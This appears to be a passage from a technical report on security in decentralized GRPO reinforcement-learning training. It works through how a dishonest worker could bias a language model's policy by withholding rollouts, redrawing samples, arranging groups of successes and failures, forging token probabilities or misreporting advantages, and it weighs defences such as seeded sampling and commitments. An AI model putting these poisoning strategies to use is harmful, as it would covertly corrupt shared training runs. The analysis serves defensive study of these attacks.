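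Developers run into this kind of selection bias on their own clusters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that under asynchronous generation, short answers finish first and dominate the early training batches. To counter this, the developers limit how many rollouts from each dataset run at once and discard some of the short answers that return early. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that training on rollouts in order of arrival can create a spurious link between length and reward. Its trainer generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, so that long ones have time to finish. It then sorts rollouts into bins by length and draws from every bin for each batch.

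*DORA* (2026) argues that long responses carry rich learning signals, so discarding them can weaken training. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a system that starts 25 per cent more prompts than it needs, and 25 per cent more responses per prompt, and keeps the first to finish. It saves the slow prompts for occasional long rounds, where every response may run to its full length. This keeps slow prompts in the data, but the short rounds still favour shorter responses to each prompt. *RollVerify* (2026) instead caches unfinished responses and resumes them in the next round under the updated policy.

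The machines in an open pool vary more, and the operator has less control over them. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five versions of the weights, and Jaghouar and colleagues note that the run typically rejected or discarded rollouts from outdated versions. Long answers from slow consumer cards are the most likely to arrive too late. A selective worker can also pass off rollouts it deleted as ones it failed to finish, because the two look the same to the trainer.

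### Training without failures, or without successes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) provide the closest experimental evidence in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, where they deliberately trained on only part of the data. They used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and 7,500 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. One version learned only from correct rollouts and another only from wrong ones. The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also depends on how varied the attempts are.

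| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO on all rollouts | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Training without failures did little harm to pass@1, and on the AIME competition problems it gave the best score. But with 256 attempts per problem, the model scored worse than it had before training. The AIME result at 256 attempts is based on very few problems, since AIME 2025 has only 30, but the same pattern appears on the much larger MATH test. A second model, Qwen3-4B, did worse. Training on successes alone failed to improve it and lowered its scores on two of the three tests.

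Zhu and colleagues explain the difference at the level of single tokens. Rewarding a sampled token raises its probability and lowers that of every alternative, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. Penalising a sampled token spreads its lost probability over the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. Training on failures therefore preserves other possible solutions, and a worker who withholds failed samples would make the policy less varied.

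A trainer who watches only accuracy might miss a fall in entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different outputs. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with rejection sampling, which keeps only the correct completions and trains the model to imitate them. With importance ratios and clipping added, rejection sampling averaged 56.1 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 56.3 for GRPO. On a smaller Llama model the scores were 27.6 and 28.4. Rejection sampling improved faster over the first 100 to 200 iterations, but GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid fall in entropy under rejection sampling.

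*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports that account with a test that kept GRPO's advantages. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages reduced entropy more than any other method in the comparison, while training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages kept entropy high.

Losing successes can do harm, though. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on failures alone works about as well as training on successes alone where the model is already strong. On logic tasks where the model was weak, successes alone were the more reliable signal. The damage from withholding samples therefore depends on the task as well as on which samples are withheld.

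These studies removed every success or every failure, while a worker who wants to stay hidden would remove far less. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRPODropout*, come closer to that. Their trainer removes a few genuine correct rollouts, choosing the ones the policy was already most likely to write. Their analysis gives an estimate of how much each rollout changes the policy's entropy in a small update:

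$$h_i=\frac{\hat A_i}{G}\,(u_i-H)$$

Here $\hat A_i$ is the rollout's advantage, $G$ the group size, and $H$ the policy's entropy for that prompt. The surprisal $u_i$ is the negative logarithm of the rollout's probability, so it is large for an unusual answer. Rewarding a common correct answer lowers entropy, while rewarding an unusual one raises it, so a worker who wanted a narrower policy would withhold the unusual correct answers.

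The experiments covered three models and ten benchmarks. The trainer removed 12.1 per cent of the rollouts in groups with nonzero advantages. By the end of training, entropy was about 5.5 times as high as under ordinary GRPO on the training problems and 3.6 times as high on held-out ones. The average score was also 1.55 points higher than under ordinary GRPO. Leaving out about an eighth of the rollouts can evidently change a policy a great deal, at least when the selection covers the whole batch.

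However, Deng and colleagues knew what they had removed and corrected for it. After positive advantages are removed, the remaining advantages no longer average zero, and in their analysis every unsampled answer then gains or loses probability at the same rate regardless of its quality. They therefore recentred the remaining advantages. A trainer who never sees the missing rollouts can't make that correction.

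This evidence is all indirect, because in each study the trainer openly filtered everyone's data, not just one worker's share, to improve the model. A worker who supplies whole GRPO groups couldn't reproduce the success-only condition, because GRPO learns nothing from a group with only correct answers. In the nearest published attack, *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a malicious data provider alters part of a fixed dataset instead of withholding genuine samples from a policy that is still training. A direct test would have one worker withhold correct answers in a chosen style while the others stay honest, then measure how the style's frequency changes.

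### Fixing the prompts and the draws

In INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues used seeded prompt assignment to stop workers from picking easy or previously completed problems. Each node computed its seed by multiplying its address by the step number and adding the number of submissions it had already made in that step.

Neither the rule nor the proofs of computation limit how many times a worker can answer an assigned problem before sending anything. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail's proof, which takes the 32 largest hidden-state entries at every token, and says that it keeps out rollouts from outdated or modified checkpoints. Completions that a worker has resampled from the right checkpoint also pass this check.

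A validator could look for redrawing by comparing a worker's rollouts with samples the validator draws from the policy. This takes a lot of compute, since one such test of model outputs needs about 100 reference completions per prompt. The comparison may also miss a change in behavior that its statistics don't measure.

Seeded sampling is a more direct defence, because it leaves the worker only one valid draw. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, called a logit. A common way to sample is to add random noise $g_i$ to each logit, scaled by a temperature $T$, and to choose the token with the largest total:

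$$o_t=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+T g_i)$$

If the noise added to each token's temperature-scaled logit follows a Gumbel distribution, picking the token with the highest total selects each token with the right probability. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.0, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces noise of 0.1 and 1.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so the less likely token is picked. Anyone with the same model and seed gets the same result, unless two totals are so close that small numerical differences between GPUs reverse their order.

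*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a check called Token-DiFR. The verifier runs the finished text through its own model once, adds the noise from the shared seed, and measures how far each submitted token scores below the one that should have been sampled. In honest runs, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates. For two models with 8 billion parameters, the check reliably detected a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. For a model with 30 billion parameters, it took up to a few thousand tokens when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. Many reasoning answers are that long, so the check should usually detect a completion that a worker redrew with another seed.

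Smaller manipulations are harder to rule out. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes, and at that size the check verifies the batch as a whole, not each completion. A worker could also exploit near-ties between tokens. If 2 per cent of tokens can legitimately differ, a 10,000-token answer has about 200 places where the worker might try the runner-up token, generate the text that follows, and keep the version it prefers. This gives the worker much less freedom than unlimited redrawing, but the tests covered faulty configurations and a simple evasion by adjusting the temperature, not this kind of search.

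Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) introduced a similar check, TOPLOC v2, to cover the sampling step that the original TOPLOC left unchecked. Volunteers then generated 4 million reasoning traces on 1,253 GPUs with the check in place. The company's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 0.000925 per cent, or 37 penalties, and says that checking took a median of 25 times less compute than repeating the generation. These figures suggest that such a check would place little burden on honest workers. They don't show how many dishonest workers it would catch, and the run produced a dataset without updating a shared policy.

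Seeded sampling helps only if the worker can't choose the seed. Otherwise, the worker could try 50 seeds, keep the best completion and report its seed truthfully. A run could derive the seed from the worker's address, the step, the submission count and the completion's place in the group, much as INTELLECT-2 did for prompts. Prime Intellect's announcements don't explain who set the seeds in SYNTHETIC-2.

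### Rollouts that never arrive

When prompts and seeds are assigned, a worker has only one valid completion for each place in the batch, but it can still look at that completion and decide not to send it.

INTELLECT-2's formula would limit this kind of selection if it also fixed the random draws. The submission count rises only when the worker submits something, so a worker that dislikes its next file can't skip it and is stuck with it until the next step begins. If half of its files suit the worker and it stops at the first one that doesn't, it sends an average of one file per step.

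A worker with several identities can weaken this limit, because each address has its own sequence of files and the worker can abandon one and continue with another. The seeds also depend only on numbers known in advance, so someone could calculate the assignments for many addresses and register the most useful ones. The cost of these identities depends on the network's rules for registration and pay.

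Larger files reduce what a worker can gain by withholding one. In the example of the two styles, suppose the worker must send each group of 16 completions whole or not at all. If it sends only the half of its groups that most favour A, the trainer pushes A roughly 1.7 times as hard as B. If the unit is a file of 256 completions, the same strategy makes the trainer push A only about 14 per cent harder than B, because large samples resemble one another more closely. However, larger files also mean that an honest worker loses more work if its machine fails.

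A commitment can stop a worker from trimming a file late. The worker publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the file's contents before they are revealed. In *VeriLLM* (2025), nodes first commit to their hidden states, and the combined fingerprints then determine which positions the verifiers check. *OVIG* (2026) likewise assumes that audit targets are chosen at random only after the provider has posted its commitments. In an open reinforcement-learning run, this would keep a worker from changing or removing rollouts once it knew which ones the validators would inspect. Seeded sampling would still be needed, because a commitment wouldn't show whether the worker had redrawn rollouts before committing.

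*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the owner of a private dataset must disclose a random sample without picking the flattering items. The two main attacks it names are backdating a commitment after the draw and registering several commitments under one name to show only the best. The second is also selective submission, but of commitments instead of samples. The proposed system has independent servers record when each commitment existed, and it uses a randomness beacon, a public source of random numbers that no single party can predict or control. An open run could mix a beacon value into its seeds after workers have registered, so that nobody could choose an address for its future assignments.

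A completeness rule would address the missing rollouts. The worker accepts a list of prompts and seeds, and the trainer uses its work only if every completion on the list arrives. Seeded sampling allows a stronger version, because another machine with the same weights can regenerate a missing completion almost token for token, so withholding it only causes a delay. Neither INTELLECT-2 nor grail appears to have had such a rule.

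The rule has drawbacks. A trainer can't distinguish a withheld rollout from a crash, so penalties for missing work also fall on volunteers with unreliable machines. Long answers miss deadlines most often, so a strict deadline without regeneration would bring back the accidental bias towards short ones. Regeneration duplicates some work, and the replacement machine might belong to the same party as the first. The trainer can avoid that second problem by regenerating missing completions on its own GPUs, which is practical if few go missing.

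## How can the make-up of a GRPO group distort its advantages?

Withholding samples would bias any policy-gradient method. GRPO adds a problem because the other completions in a group affect how strongly the trainer reinforces each one. The size of this effect depends on how many of the group's completions are correct and who supplied them.

### Advantages when every reward is 0 or 1

Suppose a share $m$ of a group's completions is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean reward is then $m$. A correct completion lies $1-m$ above the mean and a wrong one lies $m$ below it, so the variance is

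$$\sigma_r^2=m(1-m)^2+(1-m)m^2=m(1-m)$$

Dividing each distance from the mean by the standard deviation leaves only two possible advantages:

$$\hat A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m}}$$

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived both formulas from the policy's success rate, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves them for a finite group. Only the number of correct answers matters, not what the answers contain.

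With binary rewards, the rarer outcome gets the advantage of larger magnitude. If only one completion in a group of $G$ is correct, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.87 for a group of 16, and if only one is wrong, its advantage is the negative of that. Non-binary rewards can't produce a larger advantage, because an extreme reward also raises the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, as does the derivation in *SPPO* (2026). This lowers the magnitude of every advantage in a group of 16 by about 3 per cent, so the maximum becomes 3.75.

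The total push on the correct answers is their share of the group, $m$, times their advantage, which equals $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. The wrong answers get an equal push downwards. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that GRPO's objective weights the whole group by the same quantity.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total upward push |
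|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 3 | +2.08 | −0.48 | 0.39 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

### Sharing a group with an attacker

In the horizontal arrangement, an attacker supplies only some of the completions for each prompt. For example, a group of eight might contain four completions from honest workers, two of them correct, and four from an attacker. The figures below come from the formulas, not from a training run.

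| Attacker's four answers | Advantage of an honest correct answer | Advantage of an honest wrong answer | Net push on the attacker's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| All correct | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.29 |
| All wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.29 |

The same honest answer, with the same reward, therefore counts three times as much in one case as in another. But a correct answer always gets a positive advantage and a wrong one a negative advantage, so a lazy worker who sends rubbish changes the size of the updates without making the policy learn the honest workers' mistakes.

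The last column shows what the attacker gains. If it supplies a share $a$ of the group and its answers are correct at rate $s_a$, while honest answers are correct at rate $s_h$, the net push on its texts is

$$\frac{a(1-a)(s_a-s_h)}{\sigma_r}$$

A habit that appears in all of the attacker's texts and in no others is reinforced only if the attacker is correct more often than the honest workers. If the attacker is correct equally often, the advantages of its correct and wrong answers cancel out. Any advantage the attacker's texts gain is lost by the others, so the honest workers' usual style becomes less likely even if half of their answers are correct. This follows from the definition of the advantage, though it doesn't seem to have been published in this form.

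When the policy already succeeds half the time, a worker can easily be correct more often by collecting four correct answers from about eight draws and deleting the rest. Sending only wrong answers makes the attacker's own texts less likely, which helps only an attacker who wants the policy to drop a feature those texts share.

### Why sending only successes fails

A worker can't teach the policy a style by filling a group only with correct answers in that style, because GRPO reinforces an answer only when its group also contains one with a lower reward. In the vertical arrangement, the worker holds the whole group, so it could draw many completions and submit 16 correct ones that use the style. But all 16 rewards would equal the group's mean, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

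This protection depends on the rewards being binary, and INTELLECT-2's were not, because of its length penalty. Suppose all 16 answers are correct, but eight hit the target length exactly and the other eight miss it by ten tokens. With a penalty of 0.0003 per token, the rewards are 1 and 0.997. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong. A worker could therefore send only correct answers and still teach the policy to prefer one style, by making sure the answers in that style were closest to the target length.

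A group without a training signal can also affect which problems the policy sees later. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, the documentation for the current version of its prime-rl training framework, describes an optional sampler that tracks the latest mean reward for each problem. In the example settings, a problem with a mean above 0.75 counts as easy, and the sampler picks it one fifth as often as a problem of normal difficulty. If an open run used such a sampler, a worker could make a problem appear less often by submitting 16 successes for it.

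### The half-and-half group

A vertical worker who wants its chosen answers to count has to send failures with them. Let a share $p$ of the group consist of rewarded completions that contain the unwanted behaviour, and let everything else fail. The push on the chosen completions is then

$$p\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The total advantage of the chosen completions, divided by the group size, is greatest when they make up half the group, where it equals 0.5. Choosing fewer completions gives each a larger advantage but leaves fewer to reinforce, while choosing more shrinks the advantage of each. Any share between 20 and 80 per cent gives at least 0.4, or 80 per cent of the maximum.

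Blagoev and colleagues reached the same result in a calculation for groups of 12, 16, 24 and 32 completions, with a reward of 1 for poisoned answers and 0 for all others. They found that the effect peaks when roughly half the group is poisoned and is still relatively strong at one fifth. They therefore suggest that a vertical attacker fill the other half of the group with gibberish. Their training ablation varied the share of poisoned completions in a horizontal attack, where the other completions came from honest models, so it doesn't directly test a group that is half poisoned and half gibberish.

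A worker doesn't need gibberish, which would probably fail INTELLECT-2's check on token probabilities, because genuine wrong answers from the policy also get a reward of 0 and pass every plausibility check. In the earlier example, correct answers in styles A and B each make up 30 per cent of the samples, and wrong answers in each style make up 20 per cent. A worker can collect eight correct A answers and eight wrong B answers in a little over 40 draws and submit them as a group. Without the division by the standard deviation, the net push is then +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, about seven times the 0.037 produced by withholding half of the wrong A answers.

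A validator might look for groups that are too regular. If the policy solves a problem half the time, an honest group of 16 contains exactly eight correct answers in only about 20 per cent of cases, and five such groups in a row would happen by chance about three times in 10,000. But an attacker can vary the number from group to group and lose little, because the curve is flat. A half-wrong group is more suspicious on a problem that the policy nearly always solves, but to notice it the validator needs its own estimate of how hard each problem is. In the vertical arrangement, it may have no other worker's answers to the same problem to compare. Seeded sampling doesn't need such an estimate.

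### When the other completions also succeed

An attacker in the horizontal arrangement can't choose the failures. Suppose its completions make up a share $p$ of the group and all succeed, while honest completions succeed at rate $h$. The group's share of correct answers is then $m=p+(1-p)h$, and the push on the attacker's completions is $p\sqrt{(1-m)/m}$.

When the attacker supplies a quarter of the group and honest workers always fail, the attacker's push is 0.43. If honest completions succeed half the time, $m$ rises to 0.625, each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.77, and the push falls to about 0.19. If they succeed 80 per cent of the time, it falls to about 0.1. The share of the group that gives the attacker the largest push also changes. If honest completions succeed half the time, the push peaks at 0.30, when the attacker supplies about 62 per cent of the group.

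These values assume binary rewards and don't appear in Blagoev and colleagues' paper, which models honest rewards as a bell curve. They also found that the effect shrinks as honest workers improve, but judged it still strong at an average honest reward of 0.4. At that average, the binary formula gives an attacker who supplies a quarter of the group a push of 0.23, about half of what it would be if every honest answer failed.

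A horizontal attack should therefore be most effective early in training or on hard problems, where few honest answers succeed. A vertical attacker can keep its push at 0.5 however good the policy becomes, as long as it can still find or write wrong answers. Consistent with this difference, when Blagoev and colleagues reduced the attacker's participation in training experiments, horizontal attacks eventually failed, while the vertical attack they tested lost little of its effect.

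### Changing the formula

Several variants of GRPO change the normalisation, usually to improve learning rather than security. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. Prime Intellect's documentation lists this as the current default in prime-rl. Leave-one-out compares each completion's reward with the mean reward of the others, as in the code from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*. MaxRL, also available in prime-rl, divides the centred reward by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation, which gives hard problems more weight.

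The table applies each rule to a vertical group of 16 in which the chosen completions succeed and all others fail.

| Rule | Advantage of a chosen completion | Push with 1 of 16 chosen | Push with 8 of 16 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Mean only (Dr. GRPO) | $1-p$ | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | $\frac{16}{15}(1-p)$ | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Divided by the mean (MaxRL) | $(1-p)/p$ | 0.94 | 0.50 |

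The overall scale differs between rules, but a trainer can offset the difference by changing the learning rate, so the useful comparison is between values in the same row.

Removing the standard deviation mostly weakens rare successes. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the effect is strongest when only one answer is correct, where it cuts that answer's advantage nearly threefold in a group of eight and by much more in larger groups. This limits an attacker who has a single good completion on a hard problem. An attacker who submits groups with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers gains relative to everyone else, because those groups still have the highest possible weight. Removing the standard deviation does fix the problem with small length differences, since the advantages in the ten-token example would be ±0.0015 instead of ±1.

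Leave-one-out does not remove the effect of the group's make-up. Its advantage is always $G/(G-1)$ times the mean-only one, so in the horizontal example an honest correct answer still counts three times as much when the attacker's answers are all wrong as when they are all correct. MaxRL changes the attacker's best strategy. The strongest group becomes one chosen success among 15 failures, which gives the success an advantage of 15, so a vertical attacker would need only one crafted text per prompt.

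With a baseline from outside the group, a worker could not immediately change the advantages of other completions. Prime-rl includes such a method for self-play, in which each agent's baseline is a moving average of its own earlier rewards. But this kind of baseline would also make naive cherry-picking effective. If the average were 0.5, 16 selected successes would each get an advantage of +0.5, even with no failures in the group.

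INTELLECT-2 and grail also average the loss differently from the original GRPO, which gives every completion equal weight. They give every token equal weight, so longer completions have more influence. If a group has eight chosen answers and eight failures, and the chosen answers are four times as long, they contain 80 per cent of the group's tokens, and the upward and downward pushes no longer balance.

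### Dropping and replacing groups

Trainers often remove groups whose completions all have the same reward. By default, prime-rl removes them after collecting a batch and doesn't replace them, so the batch shrinks. With an optional filter, it instead rejects groups whose advantages all fall within a narrow range and requests new ones. INTELLECT-2 also replaced groups that gave no training signal.

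Both approaches increase the share of training groups that come from a worker that arranges its groups so that none are discarded. Suppose the policy solves each problem 95 per cent of the time. An honest group of 16 is then entirely correct, and so discarded, in 44 per cent of cases. If an attacker supplies 10 per cent of the groups and ensures that all of them are kept, it contributes about 17 per cent of the groups that the trainer uses.

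The attacker's share of the upward push is larger still, because most of the surviving honest groups contain only one or two wrong answers and have a low weight. An attacker who submits half-and-half groups accounts for about 26 per cent of the total upward push under ordinary GRPO, 38 per cent without dividing by the standard deviation, and 53 per cent with MaxRL. No experiment has tested these estimates, and they assume equally difficult problems. A worker who used only genuine samples would also need about 160 draws to find eight wrong answers for one group. Still, the estimates suggest that filtering and normalisation can help an attacker most when the policy is already good and has little left to learn from honest groups.

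Replacement may add to this advantage if the attacker has fast machines, because the fastest workers in INTELLECT-2 were probably the most likely to supply the replacements.

### Ranking groups by quality

Grail's miners produced three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer could use in each window. According to Templar Research, the trainer discarded groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward. It then scored the rest on reward density (reward per token) and the variance of advantages within the group, and kept only the top fraction.

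The post gives no formula for the score, but the second property can't refer to fully normalised advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation gives every group a variance of 1 and all groups would rank equally. If the score uses rewards minus their mean, the variance is $m(1-m)$, which is highest when half the answers are correct. Reward density is highest when the answers are correct and short.

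An honest group of 16 answers might have four correct and an average length of 1,000 tokens, giving a reward of 0.25 per 1,000 tokens and a reward variance of 0.19. An arranged group of the same size might have eight correct and an average length of 500 tokens, giving a reward of 1.0 per 1,000 tokens and a variance of 0.25. Any score that increases with both reward per token and variance would rank the arranged group higher. The filter therefore favors the mixture of correct and incorrect answers that gives a vertical attacker the most influence on the policy, provided that the attacker also keeps its answers short.

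Ranking can also multiply an attacker's share of the training data, so a miner's share of submissions can be a poor guide to its influence. If a tenth of the submitted groups are arranged and all of them reach the top, they make up 30 per cent of the training data when the trainer keeps a third of the groups, and 40 per cent when it keeps a quarter. These figures are upper limits, since some honest groups would also rank highly.

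The same bias arises with honest miners, because short correct answers improve a group's rank whoever writes them. When miners inserted answers into the first few tokens of their completions, the completions became shorter, and the ranking may have sped this up by favouring those groups.

A trainer could reduce these effects by choosing at random among all groups with some variance, or by limiting how many groups it keeps from each miner. Either change would reduce sample efficiency somewhat, and sample efficiency was Templar Research's reason for ranking groups.

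### Checking the reported advantages

All of these attacks assume that someone computes the advantages correctly. In INTELLECT-2, the workers reported them. Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on these numbers, the bounds check, which covered both advantages and rewards. In describing the infrastructure and training recipe, they mention no step in which the trainer recomputed either.

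Outside evidence suggests that the trainer used the advantages as sent. *Peeking Under the Hood of prime-rl* (kevinbdsouza, 2025) is a blogger's walkthrough of the framework's code, done in May 2025 with help from OpenAI's o3 model. It describes a generation script that scores the rewards and a trainer that loads rows already containing advantages. A model-assisted walkthrough is weak evidence about the live run, so whether INTELLECT-2 recomputed the advantages remains unconfirmed.

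If workers report their own advantages and each value is only checked against fixed bounds, a worker does not need to arrange a group. Bounds that accept every honest group of 16 under ordinary GRPO have to allow an advantage of 3.87. A worker could report that value for all 16 completions, giving them a total push almost eight times that of the best half-and-half group. A real group's advantages must sum to zero, so no real group could produce these values, but checking each one separately would not detect this.

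Recomputing the advantages from the reported rewards takes almost no compute and would catch false advantages. A worker could still report false rewards, for instance by marking correct answers in an unwanted style as wrong, unless someone also rescores the text. The current prime-rl computes advantages in its orchestrator, the component that manages rollouts and prepares data for the trainer. However, a group deliberately assembled from real successes and failures would pass both checks, because its rewards and advantages are correct.

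## What can a worker gain by misreporting token probabilities?

Some trainers also require workers to report the probability that the model gave to each token, and use it as the denominator of the importance ratio. A worker that reports a third of the true probability triples the ratio. This changes how much the token affects the policy update, even though the text and its reward are genuine. The worker gains nothing if the trainer computes the probabilities itself. Nobody appears to have published an experiment with forged probabilities, so any estimate of the gain has to come from the training formulas.

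### Why trainers correct for stale rollouts

Suppose the behaviour policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current policy gives it 0.3. The token appears in the rollouts two thirds as often as it would if the current policy had generated them. The trainer corrects for this by multiplying the token's effect by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5.

Without this correction, training on very stale rollouts can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 600 million parameters on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, while the program that generated the rollouts kept the initial weights. Accuracy on new puzzles fell from 8.2 to 0.2 per cent. When the trainer weighted each token by its importance ratio, capped at 2, accuracy instead rose to 20.9 per cent. Training on fresh rollouts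 raised it to 46.5 per cent. INTELLECT-2's test showed no harm from a four-step delay, so the correction probably matters less when rollouts are only slightly stale.

Age is not the only reason the probabilities differ. Workers usually generate text with a fast inference engine such as vLLM, while trainers use other software, such as PyTorch's FSDP. The two programs give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Li and colleagues separate the two causes by running the old weights on the trainer's software:

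$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_b}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_b}$$

$\pi_b$ is the probability from the worker's engine, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the trainer computes with the same old weights. If a token's probability is 0.30 under the current policy, 0.25 under the old weights on the trainer, and 0.24 on the worker's engine, the ratio is (0.30/0.25) × (0.25/0.24), or about 1.2 × 1.04 = 1.25.

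A trainer can compute the first factor itself if it has kept the old weights and knows which version the worker used. Only the second factor requires the worker's reported probabilities. Li and colleagues found that the second factor stays about the same size throughout training, while the first grows as the policy moves away from the old weights.

### Forged probabilities under GRPO's clip

The effect of a false report depends on the sign of the advantage, because GRPO's clipped objective treats good and bad completions differently. Suppose the clip width is 0.2 and a token's honest ratio is 1. A worker who reports a third of the token's true probability raises the ratio to 3.

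When the advantage is positive, the objective takes the smaller of $3\hat A$ and $1.2\hat A$, which is $1.2\hat A$. That value doesn't depend on the weights, so the token contributes no gradient. When the advantage is negative, $3\hat A$ is the smaller value and the clip doesn't apply, so the trainer pushes the policy away from the token three times as hard as it should.

If a worker reports three times a token's true probability, the ratio becomes one third. The token then contributes a third of its normal gradient if its advantage is positive, and none if its advantage is negative.

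INTELLECT-2 caps the ratio at 4 for tokens with negative advantages. In the objective as published, a token above the cap contributes a constant $4\hat A$, which has no gradient. The cap therefore removes the most extreme tokens from the update rather than just limiting their effect, so a forger would do best to keep the ratio just under 4.

The table shows the push on a token as a multiple of the honest push.

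| Reported probability | Ratio | Positive advantage, clipped | Negative advantage, clipped | Negative advantage, with bound of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times too high | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three times too low | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 times too low | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A worker that misreports probabilities can't make the trainer reinforce a token more strongly under this objective, but it can suppress the alternatives. In the earlier example of two equally accurate styles, A and B, honest reporting makes the push toward correct answers and the push against wrong ones cancel within each style. Suppose the worker sends every sample and reports A honestly, but reports only a third of the true probability for every token in its B answers. The correct B answers then have no effect, and the push against the wrong ones grows from 0.12 to 0.36. The net push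 is 0 for A and −0.36 for B. Withholding half of the wrong A answers produced net pushes of only +0.037 for A and −0.037 for B.

Overstating a token's probability can also help the worker if the trainer makes several updates on the same rollouts. With an honest report of 0.2, the clip stops a token in a good completion from contributing once its probability reaches 0.24. If the worker reports 0.6, the token keeps contributing until 0.72, though the first push is only a third as strong. INTELLECT-2 used each rollout for only one update, so this would not have worked there.

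### Truncated weights and whole-answer ratios

Many trainers now use truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by the ratio, capped at a fixed maximum. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed it to correct for the mismatch between inference and training software. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that it stabilises training even when the rollouts come from a heavily compressed model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 2 as a typical cap.

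The weight applies to both reinforcement and penalties, so a worker who understates a token's probability can double the reinforcement if it likes the token or the penalty if it dislikes it. If the worker in the two-style example does this for correct A answers and wrong B answers and reports the rest honestly, the net push is +0.12 for A and −0.12 for B. The cap limits each token's weight, but unlike the clip, it lets the worker strengthen chosen behaviour directly.

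A stricter variant, masked importance sampling, discards any token whose ratio exceeds the cap. A worker could exploit this to suppress completions it dislikes while still sending every completion on its list, as a completeness rule requires. It would understate the token probabilities in those completions, pushing the ratios above the cap so that the trainer ignores the tokens. Seeded sampling wouldn't reveal this, because the tokens are genuine. The ignored completions would still count towards the group's mean reward, so they would still affect the other completions' advantages.

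Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, it is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_b(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}\right)^{1/T}$$

Templar Research chose this form for grail because it reduced the noise that token ratios cause, especially on long answers. This form also makes it harder for a worker to target a single token. In a 1,000-token answer, understating one token's probability threefold raises the ratio only from 1 to about 1.001.

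However, small errors in the same direction add up. If the worker divides every reported probability by 1.2, the ratio for the whole answer rises to 1.2. When this ratio is above the upper clip, a good answer has no effect on the update and a bad one counts for more than it should. A ratio for the whole answer may suit a worker who wants to promote a style, because that worker cares about whole answers.

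### What INTELLECT-2's recomputation does

INTELLECT-2's trainer recomputed the probabilities because Jaghouar and colleagues found that vLLM's figures were not numerically stable. The trainer used the policy's weights at the start of the current step, not the older weights that had generated the text. The ratio therefore began at 1 for every rollout and measured only how far the policy had moved during the step's eight updates. It did not correct for the delay of two or more steps between generating a rollout and training on it.

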